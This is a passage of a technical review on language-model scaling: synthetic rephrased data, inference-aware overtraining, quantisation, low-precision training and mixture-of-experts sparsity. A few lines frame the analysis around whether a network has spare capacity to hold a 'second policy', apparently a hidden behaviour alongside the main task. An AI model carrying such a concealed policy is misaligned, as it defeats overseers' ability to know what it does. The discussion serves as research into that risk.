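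Some recent models have trained on such text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, list the open-weight models Kimi K2 and Olmo 3 as examples, but don't separate rephrased text from other kinds of synthetic text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trace textbook-style distilled text to the Phi models and describe a stage of Llama 4's training that used synthetic reasoning data. None of the five scaling studies below trained models on agent transcripts, so the claim that transcripts use up capacity is supported only by argument.

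### The information argument

Processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source, a result called the data processing inequality. If a model trained only on a certain corpus rewrites that corpus, the rewrites depend only on the corpus and random choices of wording, so they cannot contain more information about the world than the corpus did. A model trained on other data can add information from that data, but no more. Twenty versions of a page about a river therefore supply twenty times the tokens but still only roughly one page of facts to store.

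Training on rewrites of a text should also use less of a model's capacity on memorizing exact wording than training on repeated copies, because if the wording changes every time, only the shared content helps the model predict the next version.

However, rewriting can increase the demand for storage without adding any facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks store more when they see each fact more often. A network may never store a fact that appears once on the web, but 32 rewrites would give it up to 33 chances to learn that fact.

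A deeper objection is that the theorem doesn't account for limits on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, without human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so classical information theory implies that the trained network contains almost no information, yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level. A player with unlimited computation could work out good moves from the rules, but one with limited computation has to store what it has learned about good play.

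Finzi and colleagues call the stored part epiplexity. They describe a dataset using a model that runs within a fixed computing budget, plus whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model in the shortest such description. Since a network keeps its model in its weights, computation alone can increase the capacity needed. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, and that this structure may not be useful for a given task.

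This matters most for checked solutions and agent transcripts. A theorem's proof may follow from axioms in any textbook, but a network that cannot derive it quickly has to learn the method. Checking also adds information from outside the model that wrote the solutions, by showing which attempts were right. Transcripts can add more, because an error message from real software is a new observation that the original corpus may not contain. Both kinds of data can therefore teach skills that the original text lacked, and those skills take up parameters.

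### Whether rewriting works by adding knowledge

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mixing ordinary web text with text generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbook-style text alone was notably worse. A mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets, and the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. This suggests that rephrasing does not mainly pass on the rewriter's knowledge, since the largest rewriter should then have helped most.

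Web text was plentiful in those experiments and had not been filtered for quality, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning it up. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used filtered educational text and counted the computation spent on rewriting. In its experiments with plentiful text, an outside model with 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting. On a broad test of web text, the estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22. Some of this rise occurs because a small rewriter uses less computation relative to the model in training as that model grows.

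At 10^22 operations, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on 32% rewrites scored 0.983 bits per byte (a form of loss, so lower is better), against 1.061 for natural text alone. A third of the gain came from one of the sixteen test sources, a collection of programming languages, where the score fell from 1.106 to 0.694. There was no gain on a standard sample of English web pages. The rewriter's training had included far more code than the educational text did, so here the rewriter probably did pass on knowledge that the corpus lacked.

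Roberts and colleagues then removed most of that advantage. They fixed a corpus of 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter, the same size as the final model, for one pass over it. They fine-tuned the rewriter to follow instructions using a stronger model's rewrites of only 1,000 documents. Mixtures that included the rewriter's output beat the best result from repetition alone at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting can therefore help a network learn more from a corpus without adding many facts to it.

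### How much a synthetic token is worth

Kim and colleagues reused the setup from their 2025 work, training on 200 million tokens of web text for as long as it helped. Rephrasing every document 32 times reduced the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much web text. By 32 rephrasings, the loss had nearly stopped improving. Based on average document lengths, the 32 versions contain about 18 times as many tokens as the originals, so a synthetic token helped roughly a fortieth as much as a new token of web text.

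Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the equivalent to 1.64 times. Splitting each document into pieces and having the generator write rationales leading from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The rationales were shorter than the rephrased versions, and each of their tokens was worth nearly three times as much. This fits the idea that written-out reasoning gives a network more to learn than new wording does. However, the generator was a much stronger model with 8 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues worry more about distillation with rationales than with rephrasing.

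Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put the value of a synthetic token into the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens, D′ is the number of paraphrased or repeated tokens, and η is the value of a paraphrased or repeated token relative to a fresh one. They fitted the law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. As D′ grows, η falls, and the total contribution η·D′ approaches a ceiling. The table shows the ceilings calculated from their fitted constants at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, as multiples of D.

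| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Ceiling for paraphrases | Ceiling for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 million | 1.9 billion | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 0.03 | 1.5 |

According to the last row, even unlimited paraphrasing would give a 7-billion-parameter model the equivalent of only 3% more text. This estimate is doubtful because the same constants imply that, for the 94-million-parameter model with unlimited paraphrasing, doubling the fresh text would reduce the effective total from 17 billion tokens to 14 billion. More fresh text should not reduce the total, so the formula cannot be right over its whole range.

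Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against the 7-billion projection. The run shows that rewrites can help a large model, but that model had plenty of natural text and a rewriter with more knowledge of code. The run does not show how much a large model gains from rewrites once it has used up its natural text.

### Whether larger models gain more

In the fits by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, paraphrases lose value as the corpus grows. Rearranging their formula makes the ceiling for paraphrases proportional to N^0.22/D^1.52, so on a fixed corpus a model ten times larger has a ceiling about 1.7 times as high. Larger models appear to benefit less in the table because their corpora are also larger.

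This agrees with Kim and colleagues, who kept the 200 million tokens and the generator but increased the model to 1.5 billion parameters. Every method reduced loss by at least 0.06 more than it had for the 300-million-parameter model. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well when the total was fixed at 50 billion tokens. In their experiments synthetic text replaced web text, whereas Kim and colleagues added it to a fixed corpus. The evidence therefore suggests that when a developer has run out of human text, larger models gain somewhat more from synthetic text, but it comes only from experiments with small models.

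In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) used open-weight models to write mathematics questions that combined concepts from several web documents, and then to write the answers. They continued training Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 60.0% on a standard mathematics test and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3%. The fitted error fell more slowly with extra data for the smallest model than for the other two, as one would expect if learning to solve problems needs capacity.

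Extrapolating from 4.5 billion tokens, Qin, Dong and colleagues also predict that returns will diminish after about 300 billion tokens, and that performance will peak at 1 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the 3-billion-parameter model. At 1 trillion tokens, they predict that the smaller model will be ahead, with 83.1% against 82.6%. It would be surprising if the smaller model overtook the larger one on the same data, so the predicted peaks are not good evidence of where returns flatten.

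### If synthetic text is nearly fresh, and if it saturates

If each synthetic token were worth almost as much as a fresh one, a developer with 15 trillion tokens of human text could rephrase all of it 19 times and train a dense model with 15 trillion parameters on the combined 300 trillion tokens. The parameter share of reducible loss would be 54%, the same as with fresh text, so by that measure the model would have no surplus of parameters. But it would have one parameter for every original token, more than the 0.7 it would need to store the originals word for word. Rephrasing could therefore keep parameters and data in balance while leaving plenty of spare capacity in the weights. Checked solutions and transcripts would leave less, to the extent that they teach new skills.

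If adding more synthetic text stops helping, the developer has to go back to repeating text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is 16 to 24 for repeated text, compared with about 25 for fresh text, so the best use of compute shifts slightly from data to parameters.

For rephrased text, saturation looks more likely. Compute is growing fourfold a year, so balanced training needs about twice as many tokens each year. The gains of 1.48 to 1.80 times would delay the shortage by only seven to ten months, even if they held at frontier scale. Improvement also levelled off in Roberts and colleagues' runs on 5 billion tokens. Raising the compute for their 3-billion-parameter model from the equivalent of 21 epochs to 24 improved the best score only from about 1.169 to 1.165.

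Even so, rephrasing may weaken the pressure that heavy weight decay puts on a second policy. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay was 0.8 with up to eight rephrased versions of each document and 0.4 with sixteen or more.

A better test would fix the human corpus, use a rewriter trained only on that corpus, and search for the best model size at each compute budget. If the best ratio of total tokens to parameters stayed close to the ratio for fresh text as compute grew, synthetic text would be nearly as useful as fresh text. If the ratio fell, additional synthetic text would be helping less and parameters would be becoming plentiful. Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test, but they fitted a separate law for each model size, which does not give the best size for a budget.

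Checked problems need a separate test because they may add skills as well as tokens. One could train the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens of these problems, the amount at which the extrapolation predicts the two models will be within a point of each other. If the larger model kept a clear lead, that would suggest the problems were using capacity the smaller model lacked.

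## Cheap inference and the training of smaller models for longer

The cost of running large models gives developers a reason to build smaller ones, even though scarce text favors larger ones. A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference (running the finished model) every time someone uses it. A smaller model costs less per use, so a developer who expects many users can save money by training a small model for longer, until it performs as well as a larger one.

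### The cheapest model for a given loss

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added inference to the Chinchilla calculation. Running a model takes about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes, so if it serves T tokens over its lifetime, the total for training and inference is

6ND + 2NT

Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of training compute, while Sardana and colleagues looked for the least total compute, including both training and inference, needed to reach a given loss.

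Under the refitted law, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, reaches Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. Its training takes 30% more compute, but each token it serves takes half as much, so the smaller model uses less compute in total once it has served about 2.5 trillion tokens. The table compares these two models with a third that has the same loss. Compute is in units of 10^24 operations.

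| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Parameter share of reducible loss | Training compute | Total, 10 trillion tokens served | Total, 100 trillion tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 52% | 0.59 | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 66% | 0.77 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 80% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

For 10 trillion served tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model comes very close to minimizing the total compute for training and inference. The 20-billion-parameter model needs so much more training that it uses less total compute than the 35-billion one only after serving about 39 trillion tokens. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's whole reducible loss.

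The 35-billion-parameter model is more limited by its capacity than Chinchilla on all three measures. Its parameter share is higher, and it does half as much computation per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 0.035 bits per training token, while Chinchilla can store 0.18.

There is a simple rule for how far serving costs raise the parameter share. Making a model 1% larger adds 1% to both training and serving costs, while adding 1% more training tokens raises only the training cost. The first step is therefore more expensive than the second by a factor of 1 + T/3D. At the cheapest point, it must also reduce the loss by that much more:

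α·A/N^α = (1 + T/3D) · β·B/D^β

With no serving, the share is 51%, as in compute-optimal training. If the developer spends as much compute on serving as on training, the factor is 2 and the share is 68%. At 30 served tokens for each training token, the share is 92%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has a share of 85%, so it would reach its loss with the least combined training and serving compute if it served about 190 trillion tokens.

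Saving on inference affects the capacity-cost argument more directly than overtraining alone, which does not change the value of each parameter under the additive law. A developer who wants to save on inference also makes the model smaller, which in this example raises the parameter term of the loss from 0.081 to 0.104. Removing 100 million parameters from this smaller model would raise the loss about 2.5 times as much as removing them from Chinchilla. A second policy that needs a fixed amount of storage would therefore raise the smaller model's loss more.

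The exact numbers depend on the constants in the scaling law. Sardana and colleagues used the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), which imply that the 35-billion-parameter model would need only about 2.4 trillion tokens. They also trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check whether very long training still helps. The loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and up to 1,000 for larger ones. However, a law fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of extra data at higher ratios. The 35-billion-parameter model is close to 100 tokens per parameter, but the 20-billion-parameter model is far above it and so might need more than 16 trillion tokens.

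Counting operations may also understate how much a developer saves by choosing a smaller model. A model writes its output one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating output. In one of their examples, a 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more operations than the equally good model that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest equally good model. The 1% figure comes from work published in 2022, and a service that handles many requests together can run its chips much closer to their peak speed.

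### Repeated attempts and long reasoning

Many systems now use more than one attempt, or a long chain of reasoning, to answer a question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the calculation to models that make several attempts at each problem. They measured success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. One of their two methods adds a term to the Chinchilla law:

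L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the loss on a task, and G and γ are fitted constants. The other method predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty. Both methods fix the training budget at 6ND and the inference budget at 2Nk per answer token. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Adding parameters therefore leaves fewer attempts as well as fewer training tokens, which makes the best model smaller.

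The team fitted both methods to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Eighty-five came from an earlier study of ordinary scaling, and the team trained the other 21 on far more tokens per parameter. When fitted only to the first 85, the two methods predicted the overtrained models' results with relative errors of 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Even so, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks under the same training and inference budgets.

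An overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the best conventional model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. By the 6ND rule, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21. The inference budget allowed the small model 27 attempts and the larger one about two. A task counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so the comparison is most relevant when something can pick out the right answer, such as a test suite for code. Extra attempts by a weak model may help much less when someone wants a single reliable answer.

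The advantage of overtraining remained after fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the target task. On a set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% and the best conventional one 29.0%. When fine-tuning trained the models only on the answers, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%. The recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly after fine-tuning but stayed well above Chinchilla's ratio. These results come from models with under a billion parameters, on tasks chosen to be easy enough for them, so they are much better evidence that overtraining helps than of how much it would help at the frontier.

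Long reasoning has a similar effect because it increases T. Ten trillion tokens is 20 billion replies of 500 tokens each, but only a billion replies of 10,000 tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) reports that inference accounted for 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, before long reasoning was common. If a developer spent 60% of a model's total compute on serving and chose the size that minimized that total, the parameter share would be 72%. This is a rough guide, since Google's energy use covered many models and experiments.

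Reinforcement learning adds to a model's inference before it has any users. The model generates attempts, called rollouts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, and using it for one update takes another 6N. A rollout token used for one update therefore requires as much compute as generating four tokens for users, so a developer planning a trillion rollout tokens should choose a model size as if the model would serve users 4 trillion more tokens.

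But a smaller model may need to write more tokens to solve the same problem. Sardana and colleagues assume that models with equal loss receive the same requests and serve the same number of tokens. In the worked case, the 35-billion-parameter model loses its advantage if it needs more than about 1.7 times as many tokens as the 70-billion-parameter model. This is a serious possibility, because Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more computation per token reason better at the same training loss. If that finding holds at the frontier, long reasoning could favour models with more active parameters than the simple formula suggests.

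### Whether overtrained models have less room

If long training uses up a small network's capacity, changing the network afterwards should do more damage, because less capacity is left to absorb the change. Two well-known studies found this kind of damage.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of fine-tuning OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. It then scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on general questions, where it did no better than a fine-tuned version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

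In smaller experiments, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The researchers saw no decline after fine-tuning in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with around 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the decline may appear only with more extreme overtraining.

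Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found similar damage from quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits so that a model takes less memory. They ran 465 training runs and fitted the added loss from rounding the weights after training:

δ = C · (D^a/N^b) · e^(−P/c)

P is the number of bits left in each weight, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage from rounding depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Once that ratio is high enough, further training makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

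Later work has found another explanation for much of this damage, which is that developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed open models with up to 32 billion parameters through runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantisation rose early in training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens and then jumped when the learning rate fell. If each additional token used up capacity, the damage should have grown throughout those trillions of tokens.

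The same team trained its own 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant until the final stage. Quantisation did similar damage at the end of every run. When the team repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison with this schedule, the damage to a 70-million-parameter model still grew with extra data, but more slowly, and the damage to a 160-million-parameter model stayed stable. Long training may therefore still make the smallest models somewhat more sensitive to quantisation, but the original experiments exaggerated the effect.

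*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning. It reproduced the growing loss of earlier abilities, but in a 3-billion-parameter model this forgetting increased suddenly when the learning rate fell. At that point the model also became sharper, meaning that small changes to its weights changed its predictions more.

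They also compared copies of the same model fine-tuned with different learning rates. At the same fine-tuning loss, the copies with lower rates kept more of their general ability. The copies had the same number of parameters and fitted the new data equally well, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the difference. Rofin and colleagues say they have not proved that the falling learning rate causes the sharpness. And Springer and colleagues' small models became more sensitive with longer training even though every run reduced its learning rate to zero.

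Other work from 2026 also suggests that quantisation damage is a poor measure of how full a network is. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits and found that damage varied greatly with the model's size, the rounding method and the type of task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied rounding in particular attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. When rounding reduced those heads' contribution by a similar amount, more of the damage reached the output in the larger models of two families. If spare capacity protected a network from rounding, the larger models should have compensated better.

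Fine-tuning and quantisation results are therefore only weak evidence that overtrained models have no spare capacity. The loss calculation and the ratio of storage to training text are better reasons to think that small models trained for a long time are limited by their number of parameters.

### Low-precision weights

Rounding can reduce how much each parameter holds even when it raises loss only a little. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so a 4-bit weight cannot store more than 4 bits. (Formats such as NVFP4 add a little capacity by storing a shared scale for each small block of weights.) The 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured would be close to that limit.

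But 4-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, so a developer with a fixed amount of memory can replace each 16-bit weight with four 4-bit weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that weights rounded to 4 bits store 0.7 bits of facts each, so the four would store 2.8 bits instead of 2. Low precision can therefore reduce the facts stored per parameter while increasing the facts stored in the whole model. Which effect matters more for scarcity depends on whether developers use the saved memory for more parameters or simply use less memory.

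The argument that a second policy uses up capacity also depends on when the weights are rounded. Rounding them after training may damage a second policy, but it cannot change what training selected. If the network trains at low precision, the main task and the second policy have to share weights that already hold less information.

Kumar and colleagues model training at low precision as a loss of parameters. If only the weights have low precision, the effective parameter count is

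N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/c))

where P is again the number of bits per weight and c is another fitted constant. The formula is close to N when P is large and falls quickly when P is small. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar curve with diminishing returns from extra bits. Kumar and colleagues estimated that the best precision for training was 7 to 8 bits, and that going below 4 would require a model more than four times larger to make up for the lost precision.

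More recent methods seem to reduce the harm from 4-bit training. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained a 430-million-parameter model on 12.8 billion tokens with several 4-bit recipes. The loss was 3.245 at 16 bits and 3.280 with the best full 4-bit recipe, an increase of about 1%. Rounding only the forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions, raised the loss from 3.245 to 3.275. If all of that second increase came from lost capacity, the refitted Chinchilla law would equate it to losing roughly a sixth of the model's parameters, even though each weight has a quarter as many bits. This estimate is rough because the law was fitted to different models and text.

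The true loss of capacity is probably smaller. Kim and colleagues divide the effect of low precision into a capacity gap, which reflects the best loss the rounded network could achieve, and an optimisation gap, which arises when training fails to reach it. For example, rounding can make weights jump back and forth between two permitted values, and more parameters or data won't necessarily stop this. Their scaling law, which has separate terms for such errors, predicted the loss of larger runs better than earlier laws did. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the same split among researchers, some of whom treat low precision as reduced capacity and others as an added error.

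Kim and colleagues' law also predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget, whereas Kumar and colleagues found that it depends on compute only when the model's size is fixed in advance. If Kim and colleagues' law holds at scale, the largest training runs would use 4-bit arithmetic for fewer layers, and the models would lose less capacity to rounding. However, the main experiments behind it used models with at most 0.9 billion parameters.

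### Limits of the trend

The cost formula favours a small total number of parameters only in dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the computation needed for serving depends on the number of active parameters, so a developer can add stored parameters without changing the 2NT term much. Developers who want cheap inference therefore have more reason to reduce computation per token than storage.

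The cost of inference also depends on memory traffic. To generate each token, a chip has to read the weights it uses and stored data about the earlier tokens in the conversation. Kumar and colleagues note that reading the weights limits speed when a system serves few requests at once, while reading the stored data limits it when the text is long. With many requests, one reading of the weights can serve several users, so extra parameters add less memory traffic per user. Long reasoning increases T, but it also makes the stored data a larger share of that traffic.

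Attention has a similar effect on arithmetic. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the number of operations needed to process a token at about twice the number of parameters, plus twice the product of the number of layers, the width of the attention output and the length of the text. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term exceeds the first when the text is longer than about 107,000 tokens. Beyond that length, a developer may save more computation by changing how attention works than by removing parameters from the rest of the network.

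Better hardware reduces the pressure to train smaller models when it makes serving cheaper relative to training. If a served operation costs c times as much as a training operation, the factor in the rule above becomes 1 + cT/3D. Halving the price of both leaves c unchanged, so a developer can afford a larger model, but the best parameter share doesn't change by itself. Chips with faster memory would reduce c, because memory speed limits serving more than training. But cheaper serving may attract more use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 90% fall in the cost per unit of inference over 18 months but still expect the total burden of inference to grow.

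Scarce text limits overtraining most severely for the largest models. Under the refitted law, a model half the size could match a dense model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens only if it trained on about 290 trillion tokens. That is nearly all of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate are available, and repeated or synthetic text would help less and less. Small models have much more room for overtraining, since the 35-billion-parameter model needs only 3.6 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla. Inference costs are therefore likely to keep small, heavily used models limited by their number of parameters, while developers will run out of text before they can shrink the largest dense models very far.

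## Mixture-of-experts models: more stored parameters, few used at a time

The cost of serving a model depends mainly on its active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts design lets a developer multiply the stored parameters with almost no extra computation per token. This helps when a model has too few parameters to store the information it needs, but helps much less when it needs more computation.

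### How routing works

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts. Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses 4 of them for each token.

When a token reaches the layer, the network represents it as a list of numbers, x. The router, a small grid of weights, turns x into a score s for each expert. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a set K, and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1:

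w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_(j in K) e^(s_j)

The chosen experts each process x, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their results:

y = Σ_(i in K) w_i · FFN_i(x)

The other experts do nothing for this token. The next token may go to different experts, and the router in the next layer chooses again. Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token.

Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give approximate formulas for the two parameter counts, leaving out the embedding table:

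N_total ≈ l·d²·(4 + 3·n_exp/g)

N_active ≈ l·d²·(4 + 3·n_topk/g)

Here l is the number of layers, d is the network's width, n_exp is the number of experts in each layer, n_topk is the number that each token uses, and g is how many times narrower an expert is than the network. The 4 accounts for the attention parameters, which every token uses. With 18 layers, a width of 1,024, 128 experts, 8 experts per token and g = 4, the model has 1.9 billion total parameters and 189 million active ones. Doubling the number of experts raises the total to 3.7 billion, but the active count stays at 189 million. The router scores twice as many experts, which adds about 1% to the arithmetic.

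Without some correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others untrained. Many developers add a term to the training loss that penalises an uneven load. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, gives each expert a bias that the router adds to that expert's score. After every training step, the bias goes up for experts that received too few tokens and down for those that received too many. The bias affects which experts the router chooses, but not how much weight their results get.

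### Total and active parameters in current models

Developers of open-weight models usually publish both total and active parameter counts. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its Pro and Flash models, also give the number of training tokens. For Kimi K3, the total comes from Kimi's announcement (2026) and the active count from Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. The figures for Mistral Large 3 and Large 4 come from Mistral's model pages (2025, 2026). Neither those pages nor Kimi's announcement gives the number of training tokens.

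| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity (total ÷ active) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31x | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x | not given |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16x | not given |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 20x | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22x | 32 trillion |
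| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33x | 33 trillion |

The DeepSeek figures are for preview versions. According to SemiAnalysis, the model card for the later general release of V4-Pro lists 1.7 trillion parameters.

Active parameters are growing too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 but uses more than three times as many for each token, so it is slightly less sparse. Kimi nevertheless describes K3 as a step towards greater sparsity, with a router that picks 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56. Every token also uses attention, shared experts and other parts, so the whole network has only 27 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. Between the two Mistral versions, total parameters rose by 56% and active parameters by 27%.

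A larger total also does not always mean more storage per training token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Kimi K2 can store 0.23 bits per training token. V4-Pro is larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but can store only 0.17 bits per token, about the same as Chinchilla, because DeepSeek trained it on about twice as much text as Kimi K2. V4-Flash can store 0.03.

### How sparse a developer should go

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models under several fixed budgets of training compute and fitted a surface that predicts loss from model size and sparsity. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best total number of parameters, lowered the best active number and reduced the loss. A model with fewer active parameters can train on more text for the same compute, and its larger total gives it more capacity to learn from that text.

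Sarkar and colleagues found the same trends in roughly 150 new training runs, with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and totals of up to 79 billion. Written in terms of total parameters N and sparsity r, their law is

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·r^λ + j·r^δ/(N^γ·G^η) + e

where D is the number of training tokens, G is how many times narrower each expert is than an ordinary feed-forward block, and the other letters are fitted constants. The two terms with r are the penalty for using only part of the network at a time.

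Their constants can be used to compare the two kinds of parameter in a model with 20 billion parameters in total, 1 billion of them active, trained on 50 billion tokens with G = 4. Doubling the total lowers the predicted loss by 0.020 without changing the computation per token. Doubling the active parameters lowers the loss by 0.028, but the same training compute would then cover only 25 billion tokens, which would raise the loss by 0.083. A developer with plenty of text and limited compute should therefore add experts and keep the active count low.

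Activating fewer parameters per token saves compute, which a developer can use to train on more new text. Once new text runs out, the main reason left to keep the active count low is the cost of serving the model. Scarce text may therefore lead developers to give the largest models more active parameters as well as more stored ones.

The law is less reliable outside the range of the data used to fit it. Its term c·r^λ does not shrink as the network grows, so a model with 30x sparsity would still have a penalty about 0.10 larger than a dense model's even with infinitely many parameters. That is implausible, because a thirtieth of an infinite network is still infinite. Sarkar and colleagues note that the data determine most of the constants only in combination, not individually.

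Liew and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that lower sparsity is better for a given number of total parameters. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for active parameters alone and 98% for total parameters together with the ratio of experts to experts used. They therefore advise developers to use as many total parameters as memory allows, then activate as many experts as the inference budget allows.

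The two results are compatible because the studies held different things fixed. Abnar and colleagues fixed training compute, so a less sparse model had to train on fewer tokens, whereas Liew and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, so a less sparse model received more compute. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, they also found that the best level of sparsity fell as the training budget grew.

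Liew and colleagues' fit also suggests roughly which parameter count to use in the Chinchilla law. Ignoring a small penalty for the number of experts, it gives about two thirds of the weight to total parameters and one third to active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would then be equivalent to a dense model with about 480 billion parameters. The parameter term would make up 64% of its reducible loss, compared with 54% using its total count and 80% using its active count. This extrapolates very far from the small models used in the fit, but it suggests that extra experts make up for part, though far from all, of the parameter shortage measurable in loss.

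Hardware also limits sparsity. Developers spread experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results have to come back. In Sarkar and colleagues' estimates for 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one.

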